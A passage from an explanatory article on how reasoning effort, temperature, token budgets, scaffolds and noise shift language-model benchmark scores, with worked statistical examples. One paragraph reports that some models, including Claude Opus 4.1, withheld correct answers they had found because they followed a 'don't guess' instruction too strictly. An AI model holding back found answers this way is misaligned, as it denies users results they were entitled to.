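| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.6% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |

DeepSeek improved at every step and gained 10.07 points in total, with a 95% interval from 7.41 to 12.80. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest with reasoning off, but its differences from the other settings could be due to chance.

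Qwen3.8-Max was 5 points ahead of DeepSeek with reasoning off and 6 points behind when both models were at their top reasoning settings. On the benchmark's main leaderboard, both models score 62.5%. All three comparisons are accurate, but each on its own would give a reader a different impression of which model is better at this task.

In the proof-grading experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved like Qwen3.8-Max. Its agreement with the human graders was 0.840 at both the default and high settings, although it used more than four times as many reasoning tokens at high. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out. The cost of grading the sample rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

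More reasoning may have had little room to improve Gemini's grading, because the task included a correct solution to compare against and some of the remaining disagreements with the human graders were debatable. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which a panel of three cheaper models had disagreed with the human grader. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human on 22 and with the panel on 18.

A comparison of Gemini and gpt-oss-120B that left out gpt-oss's effort setting could therefore show either a large lead for Gemini or a near tie. At minimal effort, gpt-oss scored about 12 points below Gemini's 0.840, though on a different sample of proofs. At xhigh, it scored 0.875 in its first run on Gemini's sample and averaged 0.851 over four runs.

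### When more reasoning lowers the score

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found several tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. They included simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which could distract a model that reasoned for longer. The researchers designed these tasks to bring out the problem, so the results show that it can happen, but not how common it is on ordinary benchmarks.

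Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and people often cite this as a different kind of evidence that extra reasoning can hurt a model. Warner and colleagues saw this pattern in most of the reasoning models they examined, including gpt-oss, and Kaiser and colleagues saw it in the length data described earlier. But the pattern could occur even if extra reasoning never hurt the model.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A model uses 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and it uses 3,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 30% right. Its correct answers average 1,125 tokens and its wrong ones about 2,690. The wrong answers are 2.4 times as long because the model reasons for longer on the hard questions, which it is more likely to get wrong. Length has no effect on accuracy within either group of questions.

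An evaluator who wants to know whether reasoning itself lowers scores has to give the same model the same questions at different effort levels. Warner and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, and its scores mostly rose with effort, even though its wrong answers were longer than its right ones. They conclude that hard questions cause the extra reasoning, which seems right for these models. Scores did not follow this pattern on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research abstracts, or on MedHALT-NOTA, a test built around "none of the above" answers. These may be real cases of inverse scaling, but with about 20 datasets, two exceptions could also occur by chance.

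Qwen3.8-27B may be another example. It scored 54.6% on the mock-politeness benchmark at low effort and 52.1% at xhigh, slightly above its score with reasoning off. The 2.5-point drop is based on a single run at each setting. The 3.1-point gain from off to low had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.0 points. The interval for the drop is probably about as wide, in which case it would include zero.

Kang and colleagues also capped each response at 32,768 tokens and gave no credit for invalid answers. The model's score could therefore have fallen at xhigh because it ran out of tokens more often, not because the extra reasoning led it to worse answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash had this problem in the guessing game described earlier.

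Noise also makes peaks in the middle of the range look more common than they are. If four effort levels were equally good, chance would put one of the lower three on top in three cases out of four. A claim that one model "peaks at low effort" therefore needs support from repeated runs or a drop much larger than 2.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score halved between "none" and low effort, which is large enough to take more seriously, though in an interactive game each decision affects what the model sees next.

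## Budgets and sampling in agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark gives a model a task, such as fixing a bug or changing a flight booking, and uses a scaffold to run it over many steps. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, the model reasons and chooses an action, and the next request includes the result. Temperature, effort and the output limit apply to each request, and the whole run may also have limits on steps, tokens, time or money.

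### How small differences add up

One sampled token can change every later step an agent takes, whereas on a multiple-choice test an unlucky draw can spoil only one answer. For example, a coding agent that happens to open the wrong file may edit it, break something, and spend the next twenty steps on errors it caused.

If a task takes 50 steps and each step has a probability q of an error that ruins the run, the chance of success is (1 − q)^50, which is 61% when q is 1% and 36% when q is 2%. A change in temperature that raised the error rate from 1% to 2% would be hard to detect on single questions, but it would lower the success rate on this task by about 24 percentage points.

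Agents can recover from errors, although some are much better at it than others. *GTAGym*, whose tasks come from missions in the game GTA V, marked the first error in each run and checked whether the model was making progress again within ten decisions. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 65.7% of these cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.3%, while the other four models recovered in 22% to 26%. In the 50-step example, doubling q from 1% to 2% would lower success from 85% to 72% for a model that recovers from two thirds of its errors, and from 69% to 47% for one that recovers from a quarter. The same change in a setting can therefore lower one model's success rate much more than another's.

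Token use also grows quickly with the number of steps, because each request usually repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds a tokens to the conversation, a run of n steps sends the model roughly

`total input = a × n(n + 1) / 2`

tokens, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input. One experiment in *GTAGym* halved the longest action that the model could take, from 1 second of game time to 0.5. The average number of rounds rose from 62.6 to 121.2, and the input rose from 4.32 million to 11.20 million tokens per task. That is 2.6 times the input for 1.9 times the rounds. The scaffold summarises long conversations, which probably kept the increase below what the formula predicts.

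### How higher effort can exhaust the run budget

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has to fix a bug within a run budget of 200,000 tokens, which covers everything the model generates and its tools return.

| | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per step | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Other tokens per step | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Steps needed to finish | 40 | 30 |
| Tokens needed to finish | 140,000 | 225,000 |
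| Steps that the budget allows | 57 | 26 |
| Outcome | Finishes | Stopped after step 26 |

High effort helps the agent pick the right file sooner, try fewer bad fixes and take a quarter fewer steps. But each step uses more than twice as many tokens, and the agent runs out of budget after finding the bug and writing most of the fix. Most coding benchmarks give no credit for a partial fix, so the run scores zero. The agent might have finished if it had seen a countdown of its remaining tokens, as with Anthropic's task budgets.

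With a budget of 225,000 tokens, both runs would finish. Under a limit of 35 steps instead, the result would reverse, and only the high-effort run would finish, because it needs 30 steps and the medium-effort run needs 40. Readers therefore need the run budget as well as the effort level to interpret a result. The audits described earlier found that agent papers rarely report how many tokens their runs used.

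A run can fill the context window before it uses up its budget. If the scaffold kept all the reasoning in the conversation, the high-effort run would nearly fill a 200,000-token window by step 26, and the scaffold would have to drop or summarise earlier material. Summaries can omit the goal of the task. In one *GTAGym* run, Kimi K3 correctly identified that it had to reach a rooftop, but after the scaffold compressed the conversation, it pursued a driving objective instead, and its later summaries no longer mentioned the rooftop.

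Time limits matter most when the environment doesn't wait for the model. *GTAGym* normally pauses the game while the model reasons. When the game kept running instead, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the 103 navigation and interaction tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. The averages suggest that roughly 13 seconds of game time passed during each decision. In the police-evasion tasks, a player can be caught after three continuous seconds in a pursuer's view, and Sol's success rate there fell to zero. It still completed every on-foot and indoor navigation task, where nothing happens if the player stands still. The experiment didn't vary reasoning effort, but a model that reasons for longer would presumably do even worse in the chases.

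### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested whether higher effort helps on agent tasks. Their leaderboard, HAL, covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 to run.

The effort comparison tested two reasoning settings for each of four models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with no reasoning and at high effort, and o4-mini ran at low and high effort. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

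The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Ties are quite likely on some of these benchmarks. On SciCode, which asks agents to implement scientific algorithms, every configuration solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, so two scores could easily be identical.

The count is roughly what we would expect if effort made no difference. With 36 coin flips, the expected number of heads is 18 with a standard deviation of 3, so 21 is unremarkable even before allowing for ties. The runs were also noisy, because Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most configurations and two of the benchmarks had just 50 tasks. On a benchmark of that size, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of 10 points. A real gain of 3 points would produce a higher score only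 about 60% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence. But if effort had added 3 points everywhere, about 21 of the 36 comparisons should have shown an increase, and only 15 did.

The labels also stand for less reasoning than a reader might expect. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software HAL used to connect to different providers. In the multiple-choice experiment by Preet and colleagues, "medium" allowed twice as much. HAL's result therefore mostly shows the effect of turning on a modest amount of reasoning in 2025 models, and it doesn't show what happens at the max settings that current models offer.

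Across different models, configurations that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. This is consistent with the effort result, since a stronger model may both use more tokens and solve more tasks. A chart of accuracy against tokens for many models is therefore a poor guide to what one model would gain from higher effort.

Extra reasoning could plausibly hurt an agent. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld answers even after finding the right information. More reasoning might give a model more chances to decide against answering, but Kapoor and colleagues did not test whether reasoning effort made the problem worse.

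Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, later found that the HAL leaderboard had recorded about half of one scaffold's attempts at TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, as failures without grading them. Liu did not recount the effort comparisons, but TAU-bench seems to account for only three of the 36, so the count would stay between 18 and 24 even if all three changed.

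Liu also found that HAL's cost figures were unreliable. The logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for the outer call and once for the call nested inside it, and HAL added up both. In 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked, this exactly doubled the reported cost, while in 46 the reported cost was correct. One Claude Opus 4.1 run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors in October 2026 and added warnings to the leaderboard, but did not immediately correct the numbers.

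Double counting doesn't affect an accuracy score if the harness only reports the cost. But if a harness used the same counter to enforce a spending cap, it would stop some agents at half the intended budget and let others spend all of it. A paper could still accurately report the same cap for every agent.

### Effort in newer evaluations

*GTAGym* tests more recent models at mixed effort levels: high for Astra and Sol, xhigh for Qwen3.8-27B, and max for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. It limits all navigation and interaction tasks to 300 rounds and all shooting tasks to 20, and runs each configuration three times.

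The two GPT models scored about 66% on the standard version, and none of the others reached 40%. The GPT models had the lower effort label, so the difference in labels can explain the gap only if max effort greatly lowered the other models' scores.

The researchers checked this by also running DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi at high on the same 150 tasks. Max did not consistently improve accuracy over high or reduce output tokens, as it could if better decisions led to shorter runs. They warn that this is not a controlled experiment, because the results came from separate batches and compare one run at high with an average of three at max. In the main table, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same configuration ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 points, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of a few points, but probably not one large enough to close a gap of more than 25.

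This comparison did not include runs of the GPT models at the max reasoning setting, so their scores might have been even higher. On ARC-AGI-3, raising the setting from high to max added about 8 points to Astra's score on the standard harness.

Giving every model the same effort label would not have made their token use similar. On the standard version, DeepSeek generated about 26 times as many output tokens per task as Astra and scored roughly half as high. A token budget that was more than enough for Astra could have stopped most of DeepSeek's runs.

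*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) is a better test of effort in one respect, because it varied effort in a designed experiment. Two agents worked on modelling tasks at several effort levels. Token use and the length of the submitted code rose with effort, but performance improved on only some of the metrics. Within each agent, more expensive runs were not consistently better. The clear exception was Claude Code on one MRI task, where cost and quality had a rank correlation of 0.71.

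None of these studies found that higher effort consistently improved performance. But the gain on one agent benchmark is a poor predictor of the gain on another, and Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was very large.

### Temperature over many steps

There is much less evidence on temperature. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use the information a tool returns. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the model needs to call a tool, which returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised, such as a different price for a well-known share. The model succeeds if it calls the tool and uses that value in its answer.

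Soni ran all the models at a temperature of 0, then reran one of them, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, at a higher temperature. Its success rate under the automatic scoring rules rose from 75.47% to 75.60%, a net difference of one task. Responses that degenerated into repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000. This drop is consistent with the earlier evidence on looping, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

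Soni concludes that greedy decoding did not drive the benchmark's main results. That is reasonable for QwQ-32B, but the check covers only that one of the 19 ranked models, and the paper doesn't state the higher temperature it used. A net change of one task could also result from many tasks changing in opposite directions.

More importantly, these tasks are too short for errors to build up. The model gets one chance to call tools and then writes its answer, so a bad sample can't affect another 40 steps. The ReasonBENCH experiment described earlier was somewhat closer to a long agent task because its procedures called the model repeatedly, and it also found little effect on average scores. But its model wasn't working with tools in a changing environment either. Temperature could still have a large effect on long agent tasks, even though its effect was small in both experiments.

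Until someone tests this properly, the best assumption is that temperature adds variation between runs of an agent and may or may not change its average score. An agent score from a single sampled run deserves more suspicion than a single-run score on the same number of short questions.

### Separating the budget from the scaffold

Agent scores also depend on the scaffold, often more than on effort. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% (presumably percentage points). Epoch considers scaffold choice the biggest single influence on overall performance on such benchmarks.

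A scaffold provides the tools and prompts, but it also sets the sampling parameters, controls how much of the conversation the model sees, and may stop the run after a certain number of steps. When two scaffolds produce different scores, some of the gap may come from a different temperature or run budget. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of the tools alone has to keep these other settings the same.

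The interface a scaffold uses to connect to the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface compared with the older one that most providers support. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the older one on tau-bench, the family of customer-service benchmarks that includes TAU-bench Airline. Both figures come from companies describing their own products. HAL used the older interface for OpenAI's models and lists this as a limitation.

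The effects of effort and scaffold can't simply be added, as Astra's results on ARC Prize's two harnesses show. Effort changed its score by 45 points on the standard harness but by only about 3 on the one that preserves its reasoning. Switching from the first harness to the second added about 80 points at low effort but less than 40 at max. This is partly because scores on the second harness had almost no room to rise.

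*GTAGym* also compares two setups. In the standard setup, the model receives written instructions and sees at most ten earlier screenshots. In the other, it has to read its goal from the first screenshot, but OpenAI's Codex scaffold keeps a longer history and summarises it. All six models scored higher in the second setup, by 0.9 to 10.0 points. Kimi K3 led Qwen3.8-27B by about 4 points in the first setup and trailed it by about 1 in the second, although the second difference is well within the variation between runs. Because the instructions and the history changed together, the experiment can't show how much the longer history helped.

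The best scaffold can also differ by model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Running every model in the same scaffold can therefore favor some models over others, just as running every model at the same temperature can.

They also compare two runs to illustrate the effect of scaffolds on cost. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their accuracies differed by only two points. The runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold.

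Some apparent scaffold effects are noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, on 45 hard tasks. Switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same scaffold unchanged also altered 13%.

This is about six tasks, and if each were equally likely to change from failure to success or the reverse, the total score would typically move by about 5 points. The paper cites a public benchmark of terminal tasks that lists one model at 52.1% under one scaffold and 57.8% under another. On a set of 45 tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one scaffold beat another, mini-SWE-agent, by 14 points over two runs, which is harder to explain as chance.

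Other scaffold effects come from grading. On TAU-bench, HAL's general-purpose scaffold seemed to trail one built for the benchmark by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database. TAU-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent the customer a closing message and quit, which did not trigger that ending, so the benchmark recorded a failure without checking the database. TAU-bench graded only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. When Liu graded the rest under the same rules, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

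Changing effort or the step limit could cause the same kind of error, because either can affect how often an agent ends its run in the way the grader expects. An evaluator who sees a large effect from either should check how many runs were graded at each setting before concluding that the agent got better or worse.

A faulty scaffold can also waste the run budget. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 at one effort level in five scaffolds and found that token use varied markedly. Several scaffolds started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agent kept hitting import errors and retrying. Another kind of waste occurred at nearly the same rate in all five, which suggests that it came from the model or the tasks.

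With a large budget, an agent might recover from the import errors and still solve the task. With a small one, it could run out of tokens first, and the scaffold's fault would look like a failure of the model. Raising the budget or fixing the Python environment would improve the score, so the final scores alone can't show which was the problem. Logs can show this if they record why each run stopped and what the agent used its tokens on.

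## Estimating how much of a reported gap the settings explain

Most readers don't have the logs. They have two scores and whichever settings the reports mention, which is often enough for a rough estimate:

1. Work out how far apart chance alone could put the two scores.
2. For each model, collect scores on the same benchmark at other settings and note how far they range.
3. Check whether the gap is larger than chance and the settings could produce.
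4. If it isn't, run both models at the same settings on the same questions, and compare the results question by question.

A 25-point gap, like the one between the GPT models and the others on GTAGym, will usually pass the check in step 3, but a 3-point gap usually won't.

### How far apart chance can put two scores

When two models each score near 77% on a single run of GPQA-Diamond, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The scores of two equally good models would differ by 3.4 points on average, and by more than 8.3 points about one time in twenty. A 4-point lead based on one run of each model is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

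*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 26 runs on GPQA-Diamond, apparently of one model at fixed settings. Scores ranged from 62.1% to 75.8%, so two evaluators who each ran the model once could have reported scores 13.7 points apart.

The 26 scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, while the standard error formula gives 3.3 points at the same accuracy. The formula gives a larger number because it also includes variation from the choice of benchmark questions, and all 26 scores come from the same questions.

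If s is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs averaged, random draws give a gap between models A and B a standard error of

`SE of the gap = sqrt(s_A² / k_A + s_B² / k_B)`

If the run-to-run standard deviation s is 2.5 points for both models, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points with one run each and 1.25 points with eight runs each. If one developer averages 64 runs and a competitor reports a single run, the standard error is still 2.5 points, because nearly all the noise comes from the single run. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on GPQA-Diamond.

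Scores vary much more on small benchmarks. The same 26 repetitions also covered two years of the AIME mathematics competition, which has 30 problems per year. Scores ranged from 60.0% to 80.0% on the 2024 problems and from 43.3% to 70.0% on the 2025 problems.

### How far settings can move a score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this in the most detail, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (a 40-problem set from another American competition) and MATH-500. They varied one condition at a time from a standard configuration with a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and an output limit of 32,768 tokens.

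| What changed | Values tried | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that starts the random draws) | 20 runs at fixed settings | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Output limit | 4,096 to 131,072 tokens | Lower accuracy at short limits |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME |

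Higher temperatures generally improved accuracy but widened the spread between runs. Higher top-p values also tended to improve accuracy, without widening the spread. Short output limits reduced accuracy, consistent with the earlier evidence on truncation, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend allowing at least 32,000 tokens.

More runs would average out the effect of the seed but not that of temperature, although some of the apparent temperature effect is probably noise too. For AIME, each point in the sweep seems to be an average of ten runs. If a model's single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points, the standard deviation of its ten-run averages is about 1.6 to 2.5 points. The highest and lowest scores among eleven equally good temperatures would then typically differ by 5 to 8 points. Noise alone could therefore explain the 8-point range for top-p, but not a range of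 15 points. Scores tended to move in the same direction across models and benchmarks, which is better evidence that top-p matters.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but a score on 30 independent questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The larger values are presumably ranges between the best and worst runs.

Hardware can also change scores, though few people would think of a graphics card as an evaluation setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 in the same software container on the same type of card, and it scored 7.3% on their own cluster and 11.3% on a rented one. When they forced the software to use deterministic operations, another model still scored 53.0% on one type of card and 57.1% on another. A third model scored between 19.3% and 23.0% in consecutive evaluations on the same cluster.

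They conclude that 2 to 5 points of variation remain even under strict controls. That range may overstate the role of hardware. The models' scores had standard deviations of about 4 to 5 points. If each figure is an average of ten runs, a 4-point difference is roughly two standard errors, and one or two differences of that size could be due to chance.

These were small models, mostly tested on small benchmarks, and the ranges may not apply to a commercial model on a different test. Epoch AI, for example, found no significant effect of prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond in its gpt-oss experiment. It also reports that developers' scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs, although evaluators use different prompts and temperatures. A model's range should come from tests of that model wherever possible.

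### Checking the gap against both

With a range for each model, a reader can calculate the smallest gap that the settings would allow:

`smallest gap = A's lowest plausible score − B's highest plausible score`

Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 68% on GPQA-Diamond, with one run each. Other evaluations put A between 77% and 81%, and B between 65% and 71%. The smallest gap is 77 − 71, or 6 points, so no combination of the settings used in those evaluations puts B ahead. But 6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so differences in settings and chance could together explain A's lead, and the reader should go on to step 4. If B's highest score were 68%, the smallest gap would be 9 points, about twice the standard error, and it would be reasonable to accept the lead.

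This check is deliberately strict. It assumes that A had the most favourable settings and B the least favourable, which is unlikely unless somebody chose them that way. If each published score comes from one run, part of the spread between settings is also random variation, which the calculation counts twice. A gap that passes the check is therefore unlikely to come from the settings alone, though a gap that fails may still be real.

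The "plausible" settings should be those an evaluator might have used for the reported score. GPT-6 Astra got 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort, but a developer announcing a new model would be unlikely to choose low effort for the headline result. Including that score would make the range so wide that almost no gap would exceed it. It is harder to rule out that an independent evaluator left the setting at a default.

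### Splitting the gap into parts

When both models have scores at a common setting, a reader can split the reported gap exactly:

`reported gap = gap at a common setting + A's shift − B's shift`

Each model's shift is its reported score minus its score at the common setting. The formula is true by definition, since the scores at the common setting cancel out, but it shows which measurements are missing.

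In an invented example, a newer model scores 46 at its highest effort and 42 at low effort, while an older model scores 44 at its highest. The newer model leads by 2 points when both run at their highest effort, but trails by 2 when it runs at low effort and the older model runs at its highest.

With the highest effort as the common setting, that second result splits into a 2-point lead for the newer model and a 4-point loss from running it at low. Low effort could equally serve as the common setting, but nobody has run the older model there. If the older model would score 38 at low, the newer one leads by 4 at that setting, but if it would score 43, the newer one trails by 1. Without that score, we can't conclude that the newer model is better and that the settings hid this.

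The mock-politeness benchmark described earlier has all four scores for two models. A table that listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at max (68.4%) and Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning off (63.4%) would show a 5-point lead for DeepSeek.

| Common setting | Gap at that setting | DeepSeek's shift | Qwen's shift | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | −5.0 | +10.0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Each model's top setting | +6.1 | 0 | +1.1 | +5.0 |

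In the top row, the settings explain more than the whole gap, because DeepSeek is behind until it reasons. In the bottom row, the settings slightly reduce a lead that DeepSeek would have had anyway. Both rows are correct, but they differ because reasoning helped DeepSeek far more than Qwen, and the formula has to assign that difference to either the models or the settings.

The share of a gap that settings explain is undefined until someone chooses a common setting for both models. The best choice depends on the reader's purpose. A company that needs quick replies would compare the models with reasoning off, while a mathematician who can wait an hour would compare them at their top reasoning settings. The two comparisons would give the same share only if both models gained equally from reasoning.

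Effort labels don't match across vendors, so a reader could instead compare the models at equal cost or equal token use, which might give another answer.

Measuring only one model's shift can be very misleading. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives greedy and sampled scores for several models on two sets of contest problems, AIME 2025 and BrUMO 2025. The table below applies the formula to two of the models, LIMO-v2 and a weaker one listed as DS-R1-Qwen, with sampling as the common setting.

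| Contest | LIMO-v2's lead, greedy | LIMO-v2's lead, sampled | LIMO-v2's shift | DS-R1-Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 30.5 | +9.2 | −10.3 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 30.0 | 30.7 | −8.4 | −7.7 |

On AIME, greedy decoding raised LIMO-v2's score and lowered the other model's, which added almost 20 points to the gap. On BrUMO, it lowered both scores by about 8 points, so the gap barely changed. LIMO-v2's loss on BrUMO, taken alone, would have suggested that the gap shrank there, and perhaps that the model lost a similar amount on AIME.

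These shifts may reflect chance variation rather than an effect of greedy decoding. A greedy score is a single run, and LIMO-v2's sampled scores on AIME ranged from 33.3% to 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Its greedy score of 63.3% would not be unusual as another draw from that distribution. The cause matters little when judging a published gap, because a table of greedy scores would have shown LIMO-v2 leading by 50 points either way, while its average lead under sampling was about 30.

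### Reported scores and remeasured scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues also remeasured models whose developers had already published scores. The developers of the four models below all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The scores are for AIME 2024. The last column gives the number of runs that the developers averaged.

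| Model | Reported | Remeasured | Change | Developer's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 29.7% | −17.0 | 32 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% | −6.1 | 16 |
| FastCuRL-1.5B | 43.1% | 36.3% | −6.8 | 16 |
| II-1.5B | 34.2% | 32.0% | −2.2 | 64 |

OpenRS3 fell from first in the published scores, 3.6 points ahead of DeepScaleR, to last in the remeasured ones, 7.3 points behind it. In the formula, the published gap of 3.6 points equals the gap of −7.3 under common conditions, plus OpenRS3's shift of 17.0, minus DeepScaleR's shift of 6.1.

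Some of these changes may be due to chance. The remeasured AIME scores are averages of ten runs, so the standard error of a change could be up to about 3.6 points for DeepScaleR and FastCuRL, and about 3 for the other two models. II-1.5B's fall of 2.2 points is well within one standard error, and the falls of 6.1 and 6.8 points are a little under two. OpenRS3's fall is more than five standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

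Temperature, top-p and the output limit can't explain why OpenRS3's score fell so much further than the others. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues' list of the original settings, all four developers used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. OpenRS3's developers also used the same evaluation software, LightEval, as the people who remeasured it. A reader who checked all these details would have had no reason to distrust OpenRS3's score more than the others.

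Something else must have differed. The remeasurement used different hardware and probably different software versions, and the prompts may have differed too. The developers might also have published the best of several evaluations, though there is no direct evidence of this. Poorly chosen sampling values in the remeasurement probably didn't cause the gap, because Hochlehnert and colleagues say they used the best values for each model. Since several conditions changed together, the 17 points can't be attributed to any one of them.

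Evaluation software can also produce a gap, but the direct test was inconclusive. With everything else fixed, s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 in the LightEval library and 17.7% in evalchemy, while the small DeepSeek model scored 26.6% in both. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues chart the small DeepSeek model's scores at different seeds, temperatures and top-p values. The improvements from later training all fall within the spread of these scores, which they say suggests that the newer models "do not significantly outperform the base model". But in their own paired tests, which compare models problem by problem, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL improved significantly on many of the benchmarks.

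The two results are compatible. The spread shows what a careless comparison could produce, such as one that ran the old model once at a poor temperature and the new one at a good temperature. The models can still differ when both are run many times under the same conditions. A gap inside the settings range fails step 3, which is a reason to rerun the comparison, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did, not to declare a tie.

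### Understated baselines

Papers on training methods usually compare a model with its own earlier version, and the same team normally produces both scores. Even if the team uses the same settings for both, as one might expect, those settings can suit one version better than the other.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers from 2025 that claimed to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. They found that in most of the papers, the score before training was well below the one that Qwen's developers or independent evaluators had published for the same model. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a proper evaluation. They attribute these discrepancies to answer formats, failures to recognise correct answers, unsuitable temperatures, output limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

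One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500 even when training rewarded it at random or for wrong answers. The paper put the untrained model's score at about 49%. Chandak and colleagues prefer the 64.3% reported in *A Sober Look*. Prabhu worked on both the critique and *A Sober Look*, so they are not independent, but two other papers report similar scores of 64.8% and 63.6%.

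That correction adds 15.3 points to the baseline. If the trained models' scores were right, the gains would shrink accordingly:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | 1.1 |

This suggests that the model mostly learned to answer in a format the harness could parse, which a better prompt might have achieved without training.

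However, the subtraction is valid only if the better setup would have raised just the untrained model's score. A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the LessWrong version of the critique, pointed out that the evidence was equally consistent with a better harness adding 15 points to every score. In that case, the equal shifts cancel in the formula, leaving the full 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Only rerunning the trained models can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

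The critics agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They fell back on the narrower claim that a higher score after training doesn't prove better reasoning if changing the inference settings can raise accuracy by a similar amount. The commenter accepted this and suggested, rightly it seems, that the papers provided too little evidence for their conclusions, which doesn't mean the conclusions were false.

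Equal shifts seem unlikely for the largest gains. Adding 15.3 points to both sides would put the model trained on correct answers at about 93%, and it is hard to believe that the harness understated its score by that much when the model had just been trained to meet the harness's requirements. More plausibly, the trained model's score was too low by some smaller amount.

Some of the gain might come from memorisation rather than settings. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that results for Qwen2.5 may be unreliable because the models had already seen some benchmark problems during training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised, accurate rewards produced steady improvement but random or incorrect ones did not. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall memorised answers on MATH-500. Settings and memorisation could both have contributed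 to the gain, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the published scores.

### Why a chain of published scores doesn't isolate settings

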